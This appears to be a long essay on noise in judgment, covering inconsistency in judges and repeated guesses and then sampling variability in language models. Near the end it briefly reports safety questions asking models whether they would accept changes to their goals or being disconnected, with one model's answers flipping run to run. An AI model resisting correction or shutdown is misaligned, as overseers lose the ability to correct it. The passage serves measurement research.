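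At least some of the unexplained part is noise, because replacing people with formulas fitted to their own decisions usually makes the results more accurate. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's comparison, the formulas did better than the people on 42 of 52 tasks, and the average correlation with the correct answer rose by 0.07. The formulas contained no information about the correct answers beyond what people's judgments had revealed, so their advantage must come from removing inconsistency. For experts the gain was only 0.03, and the confidence interval included zero. Experts may have less noise to remove, or the formulas may discard some of the experts' useful knowledge along with the noise.

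*Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* (1983) also provides direct evidence that a formula fitted to a person's judgments is more consistent than the person. In the study, 33 students rated 50 hypothetical utility plants twice, two weeks apart. Formulas fitted to the students' ratings on each occasion agreed with each other better than the ratings themselves did. The students had fairly stable priorities but applied them inconsistently from plant to plant.

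### Disagreement between judges

Evidence about courts is harder to interpret. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues asked 208 US federal judges to sentence the defendants in 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein reworked the data for *Noise* and found an average sentence of 7.0 years, with a standard deviation of 3.4 years among sentences for the same case. Level noise (differences in judges' average severity) and pattern noise were each 2.4 years.

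Each judge sentenced each defendant once. Write judge *j*'s sentence in case *c* as

$$Y_{jc} = \mu_c + a_j + b_{jc} + e_{jc}$$

Here μ is the average sentence for the case, *a* is the judge's general severity, *b* is the judge's lasting reaction to that particular case, and *e* is occasion noise. Because each judge sentenced each case only once, the data contain only the sum of *b* and *e*. The study would have produced the same results whether the 2.4 years of pattern noise were all lasting reactions or all occasion noise. If they were all lasting reactions, every judge would have given the same 16 sentences a month later.

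Even the differences in severity might not last. If a judge dealt with all 16 cases in one sitting, a bad mood could have lengthened every sentence and made the judge look generally harsh. The same judge might have looked average a week later.

A small number of repeated cases would be enough to estimate occasion noise. If a judge sentences the same case twice, the difference between the two sentences has a variance of 2σ², where σ² is the variance of occasion noise, provided that the two draws are independent and the judge's views haven't changed. Half the average squared difference therefore estimates σ². Mandeep Dhami's research on bail decisions by English magistrates, who are mostly volunteers without law degrees, suggests a practical way to collect this data, which is to hide a few repeated cases in a long series of written ones. Written cases leave out the defendant's manner and the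 lawyers' arguments, so they can't measure noise in how judges respond to these. Judges may also be more careful in court, where their decisions have real consequences.

### Meals, weather and football

Other researchers have looked for occasion noise in real rulings. They can't observe a judge deciding the same case twice, so they check whether rulings vary with something that should be irrelevant, such as the weather. A difference in outcomes between hot and cool days suggests that heat affects judges, but only if the cases heard on those days are similar on average.

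*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings on requests by Israeli prisoners, mostly for parole. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a meal break. The finding became a famous example of hunger or tiredness affecting judges' decisions.

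The order of the cases was not random, however. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that the parole board tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. These prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. This ordering could produce a decline even if hunger had no effect on the judges. But switching from only represented prisoners to only unrepresented ones would by itself lower the success rate by just 20 points, far less than the reported drop. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

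*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) identified a different problem, which is that favourable rulings took longer, an average of 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. A judge who has six minutes left before a break, and can roughly tell from the file how long a case will take, will hear a case that is heading for a quick refusal and leave a probable grant until after the break. Refusals will then be more common late in sessions and grants more common at the start of the next one. In Glöckner's simulations, this scheduling produced a substantial decline in favourable rulings without any effect of hunger. The simulations don't rule out a real effect of meals, but the drop from 65% to nearly zero can't be taken as the size of that effect.

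The evidence on temperature is weaker still. *Temperature and Decisions* (Heyes and Saberian, 2019) analysed about 207,000 decisions by US immigration judges from 2000 to 2004 and estimated that a 10°F rise in the day's temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%, or about 1.1 percentage points. The effect disappeared when Spamann corrected errors in the data and extended the analysis to many more years of decisions.

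Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied juvenile sentencing in Louisiana after football games by Louisiana State University. In the week after the team lost a game it was expected to win, sentences were about 35 days (roughly 7%) longer. Expected losses and unexpected wins made no difference. The effect came mainly from judges who had attended the university, as one would expect if disappointment caused it. It is harder to explain this pattern by scheduling, since courts don't choose their cases according to football results. The effect seems plausible, but its size is uncertain because a strong team suffers few such upsets. The estimate therefore depends on a small number of weeks, and anything unusual about the cases in those weeks could distort it.

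### Why one cause reveals so little of the noise

If *X* is the circumstance under study, such as last weekend's football result, a judge's occasion noise on a given case splits into

$$\sigma^2 = \text{Var}\big(\text{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \text{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The first term is the part that the circumstance explains, and the second is everything else that varies between occasions. Well-spaced duplicates measure the sum of the two. Studies of circumstances estimate only the first term, and they can miss part of it. For example, if heat makes some judges harsher and others more lenient, the average effect could be zero even though heat makes every judge less consistent.

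A circumstance can seem to have a large effect and still explain little of the variation in judges' decisions. If one week in twenty follows an upset loss and sentences in those weeks are 7% longer, the added variation has a standard deviation of only about 1.5% of the average sentence. By Heyes and Saberian's original estimate, temperature would have explained even less, under 0.1% of the variance in rulings, assuming that temperatures varied with a standard deviation of 10°F and judges granted about one application in six. The reported meal effect is the exception. A steady decline in favorable rulings from 65% to zero over a session would account for about 16% of the variance, but the scheduling problems make this result the hardest to accept.

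Finding no effect of temperature is therefore very weak evidence about how consistent judges are. Fatigue, the previous case, a remark by a lawyer and many other details could each have a small effect, and together they could make a judge as inconsistent as a fingerprint examiner with a difficult print. By having judges sentence the same case twice, we could measure this inconsistency without having to guess its causes, but we wouldn't learn what to change. If a judge's two sentences usually differed by a year, the court still wouldn't know whether it needed shorter sessions, clearer guidelines or a second judge.

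## Is a person's second answer a fresh draw from the same mind?

Duplicate cases show how much a person's answers vary, but not how the person arrives at the second one. The mind might produce each answer afresh, or the second answer might start from the first. Factual questions help because they have correct answers, so researchers can check whether a person's two guesses contain the same error.

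Suppose someone's two guesses miss the truth by $e_1$ and $e_2$. The squared error of their average is

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} - \frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{4}$$

The first term on the right is the average squared error of the two guesses, and the second is a quarter of the squared gap between them. If the true figure is 30% and someone guesses 40% and then 50%, the squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The average guess, 45%, has a squared error of 225. The improvement of 25 is a quarter of the squared gap, 10². Someone who guesses 40% both times gains nothing from averaging, because both guesses have the same error.

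Psychologists call this gain the *crowd within*, after the better-known finding that a crowd's average guess beats most individual guesses. The gain also measures noise. If the two guesses are independent draws with within-person variance σ², the squared difference between them is 2σ² on average, and averaging them lowers the expected squared error by σ²/2.

### Guessing twice

In the original experiment, published in 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants did not know they would have to guess again. One group made second guesses immediately after finishing the questions, and another three weeks later. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with 611 Belgian psychology students after registering their plan. The table shows the mean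 squared errors in both studies. The last column is the typical (root-mean-square) gap between a person's two guesses in percentage points, calculated from the other columns using the equation above.

| Study and timing of second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 | 18.8 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 22.7 |
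| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 | 15.6 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 18.5 |

Averaging helped in all four groups. In the original experiment, the average had a lower error than the first guess, by 47 when the second guess was immediate and by 95 when it came three weeks later. Vul and Pashler took this as a sign that waiting makes the guesses more independent. The replication did not reproduce this advantage of delay, with improvements of 48 without a delay and 50 with one.

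Steegen and colleagues found an advantage of delay when they compared the average with the second guess instead, but they had not planned this test, and the same comparison showed no significant difference in the original data. The results for the gap between guesses were more consistent. In both studies, the typical gap was about a fifth larger after three weeks. But in the replication, the delayed guesses were also much less accurate, which cancelled the extra benefit of the larger gap for anyone who already had the first guess. This is only suggestive, because the delayed groups consisted of different people and the calculation doesn't include a significance test.

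Second guesses were less accurate than first guesses in every group, although two draws from one distribution should be equally accurate on average. Participants had to make a *different* second guess, which may explain the drop, because those who still believed their first answer had to move away from it. The gaps in the table probably overstate how much people would vary if they simply answered again.

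Rauhut and Lorenz (2011), in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, had 48 people per question guess a fact about Switzerland five times in a row. Averaging more of a person's guesses helped on some questions, did nothing on others, and made the result worse for the number of rapes registered in 2006. If people were drawing independently from a fixed distribution, the expected squared error of the average would fall as guesses were added. With 48 people, the result for one question could be due to chance, but Rauhut and Lorenz suspect that people sometimes convince themselves that their first guess was right or guess more wildly as they go on.

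People can also make their second guess differ on purpose. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes a technique in which participants assume that their first estimate was wrong and think of reasons why. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* found that taking an opposing view helped when first guesses were typically far from the truth. Difficulty matters because the worse the first guess is, the wider the range of second guesses that will improve the average. If the first guess is 10 points too high, the average will beat it whenever the second guess is between 30 points too low and 10 points too high. If the first guess is only 2 points too high, the range shrinks to between 6 points too low and 2 too high, and a deliberate jump will easily overshoot it.

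### 1.2 million guesses at a casino

The largest test of repeated guessing comes from a Dutch casino chain, which ran a competition in the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a transparent container, which in 2013 held 12,564 imitation pearls. The closest guesses won a share of €100,000, and about 60,000 players a year guessed more than once. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analyses all 1.2 million entries. It divides each guess by the true number and takes the logarithm, so that guessing double and guessing half count as equally large errors.

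In 2013, the mean squared error on this scale was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. The same equation gives a typical gap of 1.35 log units, so one of a player's guesses was typically nearly four times the other. Second guesses were better than first ones, unlike in the laboratory. Between guesses, players could think of a better method or talk to other visitors.

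The correlation between players' first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once and about 0.5 when they entered them several weeks apart. This is a test-retest correlation for a single question, so it can be compared with the 0.66 for moral dilemmas about a week apart. If each guess were an independent draw from a fixed personal distribution, the correlation would be the same at any delay. Averaging the two guesses helped more as the correlation fell, reducing squared error by 16–18% for simultaneous guesses and by about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't, but the pattern was similar in all three years.

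Van Dolder and van den Assem also worked out how many different people's guesses would be as good as endless guesses from one person. Write the error of person *i* on occasion *t* as

$$x_{it} = \beta + p_i + e_{it}$$

As before, *p* is the person's lasting deviation (variance τ²) and *e* is occasion noise (variance σ²), while β is an error that the whole population shares. If *T* people guess once each, their lasting deviations and their noise both average out, and the mean squared error of the average is

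$$\beta^2 + \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{T}$$

If one person guesses *t* times, only the noise averages out:

$$\beta^2 + \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{t}$$

As *t* grows without limit, the last term vanishes and the error falls to β² + τ². Setting this equal to the error for *T* people removes β² from both sides and leaves (τ² + σ²)/*T* = τ², so

$$T = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Van Dolder and van den Assem averaged each player's guesses in random order to remove the effect of learning, and estimated *T* at between 1.46 and 1.57. A value of 1.5 means that the noise variance, σ², is half the variance of people's lasting deviations, τ². If σ² = 1 and τ² = 2, and we ignore shared error, a single guess has an expected squared error of 3. Averaging endless guesses from one person reduces this to 2, while averaging one guess from each of two people reduces it to 1.5. However many times one person guesses,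 they can match two people only if σ² is at least as large as τ².

*T* is also the reciprocal of the test-retest correlation, because *r* = τ²/(τ² + σ²). A *T* of 1.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.67, which is almost exactly the correlation for moral dilemmas.

But guesses made close together share some of their noise, so 1.5 understates what a patient person could achieve. To allow for this, van Dolder and van den Assem let the covariance between two guesses from the same person depend on the delay Δ:

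$$\text{Cov} = \tau^2 + (1-\delta)\,\sigma^2 e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

The constant δ allows guesses to differ even when a player enters them together, and λ sets how fast the shared noise fades. The shared noise halved about every eight days, which leaves 55% of it after one week, 16% after three weeks and 5% after five. Once none is left, *T* rises to between 1.75 and 1.99, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.50 to 0.57.

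The fading could come from players forgetting their first guess, which would be carry-over in the strict sense. This would fit the finding that people with low memory spans gain more from guessing twice. But players might also keep the same method of estimating for a few days and then try another, which would make guesses close in time more alike even if nobody remembered their earlier guess. The casino data can't distinguish between these explanations. The simultaneous guesses are also a poor guide to what an exact rerun would give, because a player with several entries has a reason to spread them out.

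Moral judgments don't seem to follow the same timetable, since people reversed them about as often over two and a half years as within a week. If carry-over keeps moral answers consistent, most of it must either fade within days or last for years.

### The mind as a sampler

Vul and Pashler explain the crowd within by proposing that people's knowledge is a probability distribution over possible answers, and that each guess is a draw from it. On this theory, noise is a normal result of how people think. The simplest version, with independent draws, can't explain why the correlation between guesses falls with time. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) also object that to draw independently, the mind would need to know the probability of every possible answer, which for most questions is too much to compute.

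In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose that the mind uses a *local sampler*, which considers one hypothesis at a time and usually moves to a similar one. They base it on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that statisticians use to sample from distributions too complicated to calculate in full. Suppose someone looking at the glass of pearls starts with the hypothesis that it holds 10,000. A small random change produces a new candidate, 11,000. If 11,000 seems more plausible, the person adopts it. If it seems only 80% as plausible, the person adopts it with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays at 10,000. The process then repeats from the current hypothesis.

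The sampler will have spent time on each hypothesis in proportion to its probability after many steps, but it will still be close to where it began after only a few. Two answers given close together will therefore be similar even if the person has completely forgotten the first one. For example, if each step keeps on average 90% of the current distance from the person's long-run mean, the noise in two answers five steps apart will have a correlation of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. For answers twenty steps apart, the correlation will be 0.12.

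The casino data show the same kind of exponential decay, but they don't directly support the theory, which is about thoughts that follow one another within a task. People don't keep considering hypotheses about pearls for eight days. A local sampler could still contribute if people start from their remembered first guess when they return. Sanborn and colleagues explain anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, as the result of a sampler that has not moved far from its starting point.

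Better evidence comes from people who answer the same question hundreds of times. Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise*, had 30 people press a key whenever they thought a fixed interval had passed. The interval was a third of a second, one second or three seconds, depending on the group. Each estimate tended to resemble many earlier ones, including some from long before. Most changes from one estimate to the next were small, but a few were much larger than expected under a bell curve. Seventeen of the 30 participants showed both patterns convincingly.

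A basic local sampler has trouble producing the large jumps. Zhu and León-Villagrá's team compared it with two more elaborate samplers, one of which runs several chains of hypotheses at once. Some of these chains explore more freely and occasionally swap places with the chain that supplies the answers, which produces a jump. This multi-chain sampler gave the best fit for 28 of the 30 people. In a second task, in which ten people named animals as they came to mind, the basic sampler fitted seven of them best. Since all the candidates were samplers, neither result shows that people sample. Sanborn and colleagues describe a more demanding test, a study of price predictions in which the multi-chain sampler fitted the great majority of participants better than models without sampling.

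If people judge probabilities by sampling, their repeated estimates should vary most when the probability is near 50%. Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain on a random day in England by calling five days to mind and reporting the share that were wet. If the underlying probability is 50%, repeated estimates will have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, compared with 13 points if it is 90%. People's repeated probability judgments do vary most near the middle of the scale, and Sanborn and colleagues report that adding a constant amount of noise to a finished answer doesn't reproduce this pattern.

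Sanborn and colleagues point out that AI systems also tend to sample their responses instead of always choosing the most likely one. But separate instances share no memory, so their answers are much closer to independent draws than those of a local sampler or a person.

### Errors in the calculation

A rival explanation is that the mind tries to calculate one best answer but does so imprecisely. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task to locate the imprecision. Participants saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, about three a second, and decided which of two or three "decks" they came from. Each deck favoured a different angle, so the best strategy was to add up the evidence from all the patterns.

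Noise could enter when people see a pattern, when they weigh and add up the evidence, or when they choose a response. Noise in the final choice should be equally large for short and long sequences, but the variability grew with the number of patterns. Noise in seeing the patterns could not explain the variability either. People would have needed to confuse angles about 21 degrees apart, but when the same participants judged only the last pattern, they could distinguish angles 2.4 degrees apart. Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted a model with all three sources of noise, in which weighing and adding up the evidence accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in another.

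In a further experiment, the researchers showed every sequence again later without telling participants, none of whom reported noticing. This is about as close to an exact rerun as research on people gets, and participants still gave different answers. Someone who departs from the best answer because of a fixed habit, such as giving too much weight to the last few patterns, should make the same choice both times. About a third of the departures from ideal performance came from such habits, and the other two thirds were random.

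The result is strong evidence that much of people's noise arises in thinking, but it doesn't favour imprecise calculation over sampling. Drugowitsch and colleagues allow that the noise they measured could come from a brain approximating a calculation with a small number of samples. The long series of time estimates are more useful for choosing between the theories. If each calculation adds its own independent error, one estimate shouldn't help predict the error in the next. A defender of imprecise calculation can suppose that errors carry over between calculations, but would also have to explain the occasional large jumps. The local sampler has the advantage of explaining several features of the noise together, at least in the simple tasks that researchers have studied.

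### Moods and lapses of attention

Perhaps a person in the same mental state would always give the same answer, and answers vary only because people become tired, distracted or gloomy. In the notation of the first section, the noise would then all come from differences between states.

The tilted-pattern experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Accuracy was stable, and the share of random variation was about the same whether repeats were close together or far apart. Drugowitsch and colleagues' model also allowed for occasional lapses in which people choose without regard to the patterns. But the researchers did not measure mood, and a session of under an hour can't reveal changes that take days. A mood that lasts about a week could produce the same gradual loss of correlation seen in the casino data.

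Each time estimate resembles many earlier ones, but Zhu and colleagues note that this long-range dependence disappears when people only have to press a button in response to a target that appears at random moments. This counts against wandering attention as the explanation, because a general rise and fall in alertness should affect that task too.

Asking several unrelated questions in each session would be another way to distinguish the effects of mood from those of local sampling. A gloomy mood should push many of that day's answers in the same direction, whereas a local sampler's position on one question should have little bearing on its position on an unrelated one. The casino competition had only one question a year, so its data can't be used for this test.

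### From pearls to values

Almost all of these experiments ask about facts, so applying their results to values is an inference. There is some evidence that the crowd within extends beyond numerical guesses. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* found that combining one observer's repeated decisions about whether unfamiliar faces match improves accuracy, but these decisions also have correct answers.

Choices between gambles depend on what people want, so they are closer to values. In the research that Sanborn and colleagues review, people offered the same two gambles twice reversed their preference about 25% of the time when the gambles had similar expected values. More than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent after allowing for people's tendency to become more cautious with repetition. Substantial inconsistency remained even between the eleventh and twelfth times people made the same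 choice, so practice and memory don't eliminate it.

When one gamble is better than another whatever a person's attitude to risk, people choose inconsistently only about 2 to 5% of the time. For example, a gamble with a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is better in this way than one with a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. Their expected values are only £1 apart (£5.50 and £4.50), so moderate noise in judging each gamble's value should often reverse the choice. The noise may instead come from people weighing risks and rewards slightly differently on each occasion, as if drawing a new set of preferences. Every set would favour the first gamble here, but different sets would favour different gambles in some choices where neither is better for everyone. People may also just notice that one gamble is better and skip the weighing.

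Moral verdicts could work the same way. Someone judging the trolley case might give more weight to the number of lives on one occasion and to the act of killing on another. This would fit the results of the kidney studies, but so would ordinary noise in each patient's score. The theory of local sampling cannot yet be used to distinguish between these explanations, and Sanborn and colleagues say they still need to extend their framework to preferences.

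For moral questions, the formula for *T* has to be reinterpreted as describing how well answers estimate the population's average view. With a correlation of 0.66, unlimited answers from one person would estimate that average as well as one answer each from about 1.5 people. They would bring anyone closer to a correct verdict only if one exists and the population's average is near it.

Memory may also work differently for moral questions. While a casino player has little reason to defend last week's guess about pearls, someone who said last week that killing one person to save five is wrong may want to stay consistent, which would inflate the correlation of 0.66.

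## How does a model's answer come to vary, and by how much?

In a fresh conversation, a language model has no earlier answer that could influence its new one. If its answers to the same prompt differ, the difference must come from how the software produces each answer, which engineers can describe step by step.

### From scores to words

At each step, the model gives every possible next word a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The usual formula, called the *softmax*, gives word *i* the probability

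$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *z* is a word's score and *T* is the temperature. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps, and a temperature above 1 narrows them.

Suppose a model has to answer the trolley question in one word. It gives "yes" a score of 3 and "no" a score of 2, and scores everything else so low that we can ignore it. At temperature 1, "yes" has a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 6 and 4, and the probability of "yes" rises to 88%. In general, if Δ is the gap between the two scores,

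$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Two fresh runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the model's flip rate is 39% at temperature 1 and 21% at temperature 0.5. Larger gaps give very different results:

| Gap between the two scores | Flip rate, temperature 0.5 | Flip rate, temperature 1 | Flip rate, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 9% | 30% |
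| 10 | practically 0 | 0.01% | 1.3% |

Temperature makes a big difference when the model has a moderate preference, and very little when it has an overwhelming one.

Other settings can remove variation. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) describe two common ones. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable words, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of words whose combined probability exceeds a chosen level. If that level is 95% and "yes" has a probability of 96%, the model will never answer "no". A measured flip rate therefore depends on the settings as well as the model.

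### When one answer has nearly all the probability

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) gives a clear example of an overwhelming preference. The study used 60 sentences about people doing things that take some ability, such as baking a cake. Half contained "even" and half "only". Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rated each person's ability from 1 to 5, using four layouts of the scale. It answered each prompt 20 times at temperature 1.

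All 2,400 ratings of the "only" sentences were 5, so the average probability of any other rating was almost certainly below about 0.13%. Brousse and Radpour then tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and the answers remained highly stable. They explain that temperature can only spread out a distribution the model already has.

People gave a wider range of ratings to the same sentences. Raising the temperature is therefore not a reliable way to make one model imitate a varied group of people. Brousse and Radpour add that repeated runs show noise around a single judgment, while people also differ in how they interpret a sentence.

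The model had to reply with a single number, so random sampling could affect each answer at only one point. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so sampling can affect the answer at hundreds or thousands of points.

### How an early word steers the answer

Because each new word depends on everything written so far, a chance choice near the beginning can change the whole argument. If *r* stands for a possible line of reasoning, the overall probability of "yes" is

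$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{yes}\mid r)$$

Suppose a model begins its reasoning about the trolley with the five lives at stake 60% of the time, and with the wrongness of killing 40% of the time. It ends with "yes" 95% of the time when it begins with the lives and 20% of the time when it begins with the killing. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 65%, and the flip rate is 45.5%.

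The variance of the answers, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. It splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid r)\big] + \text{Var}\big(\text{E}[Y \mid r]\big) = 0.0925 + 0.135$$

The opening accounts for 0.135 of the variance, or 59%. By the last step, the model usually gives one answer a high probability, so a researcher who looked only at that step would miss the source of most of the variation between runs.

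Lowering the temperature reduces the flip rate less in this example than it would for a one-word answer. If we treat the opening and the verdict as one draw each, halving the temperature reduces the flip rate only from 45.5% to 41%. The same change would reduce it to 35% for a model that answers in one word and says "yes" 65% of the time. At the lower temperature, the reasoning model's verdict matches its opening more often, but it still begins on the less likely side 31% of the time.

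### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers

At temperature zero, the software always takes the word with the highest score instead of drawing at random. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but on shared servers it often doesn't.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, then does the same after adding the other 4, so the total is 1,230. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,230 makes 1,238, which it rounds up to 1,240.

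*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. No information passes between the requests. The post rejects a common explanation, that answers vary because the many parts of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. The same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives exactly the same result every time.

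To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). After that, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two responses picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time.

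Answers can be worded differently and still agree, and both birthplaces are correct. Joshi and colleagues report that final answers, such as the letter chosen on a multiple-choice test, are often much more stable than the text around them. But they also cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on a whole set of tasks changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

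Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when two words are almost tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completing a recipe gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, and a slight error reverses their order. Rounding would not change a one-word verdict with a score gap of 1, but it can change a long argument, because a near-tie at any word can alter everything after it. If rounding had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each word, a thousand-word answer would have a 63% chance of diverging. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that models that reason at length are especially vulnerable, since small differences in early words can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

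Engineers can prevent this by making the software add numbers in the same order however many requests there are. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's texts were identical. The change also slows the software. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix for SGLang, a system for running language models.

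Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical output the default, because it hides the model's distribution of possible answers. This is a good point for anyone measuring values. At temperature zero, a model that assigns 51% probability to "yes" and 49% to "no" answers "yes" every time, as does a model that assigns them 99% and 1%. Only repeated sampling at a nonzero temperature or checking the probabilities directly will distinguish the two.

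Even at temperature 1, a model will give the same answer each time if the *seed* and the order of addition stay the same. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is the number it starts from. Whether exact reruns of a model vary therefore depends on whether the seed counts as part of the model's state. For comparisons with people, it makes sense to leave the seed out, because it has nothing to do with the question or with what the model has learned.

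### Are a model's errors consistent?

Repeated runs can also show whether a model tends to make the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias and variance, as Kahneman did with judges' errors. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence":

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum (\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance})}$$

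with the sums taken over all the questions in a set.

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly with probability *q*. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its expected squared error is *q*, its squared bias is *q*² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Two models can have the same accuracy but different error-incoherence. If each is wrong 20% of the time, one might have a 20% chance of error on every question, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.8. The other might always be right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, which gives 0. The main multiple-choice results use a related measure based on logarithms of probabilities, but the squared-error version shows the same patterns.

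Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, real software bugs and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They ran each question at least 30 times. They repeated the safety questions exactly, but for the science and general-knowledge questions they used ten different sets of worked examples and ran each three times, so those results mix sampling noise with the effects of changing the context.

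The safety questions are the closest to questions about values. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every run. If the answers were evenly split, two runs would disagree half the time, the highest possible flip rate for two options. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable. Llama, by contrast, gave the "only" sentences the same rating every time. Sampling noise can thus range from almost none to nearly the maximum, depending on the model and the question.

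Thirty runs are enough to detect an even split, but not to rule out rare answers. An answer with a 1% probability would be missing from 74% of sets of 30 runs. Hägele and colleagues found that their averages over many questions stabilized at about 30 runs, but the figures for single questions did not necessarily stabilize by then.

### Does longer reasoning make answers vary more?

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer and on software bugs that took more actions to fix. Open-ended safety questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the spread. The spread also tended to grow with the length of the reasoning.

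Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer runs.

One critic pointed out that this still doesn't show a property of the models. Some questions may have several answers that a long argument can support but only one or two that a short argument can, in which case long runs would produce more varied answers whoever was doing the reasoning. Also, nobody assigned the lengths, so length may not cause the variation. The early words that send a run towards an unusual answer may also make it long.

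Deliberately changing the amount of reasoning is a better test of cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget on the science questions, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length by itself made errors less consistent, error-incoherence should have risen. Long reasoning therefore looks more like a sign that a model is uncertain than the cause of its inconsistency. The researchers suggest that larger budgets may help models find and correct their mistakes.

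A hard question can produce errors that vary, or it can produce the same wrong answer every time, for example when it invites a popular misconception. Researchers therefore have to measure which kind of error becomes more common as tasks get harder. This answers another critic, who called the main result trivial on the grounds that harder tasks lead to more slips and slips are variance by definition.

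Averaging several runs reduces the variance. For o4-mini on the science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. If variance makes up 80% of a model's error, averaging four runs cuts the total error by 60%, and variance then makes up half of the remaining error.

### Are larger models more consistent?

The evidence on model size is mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy general-knowledge questions, the share of error due to variance fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

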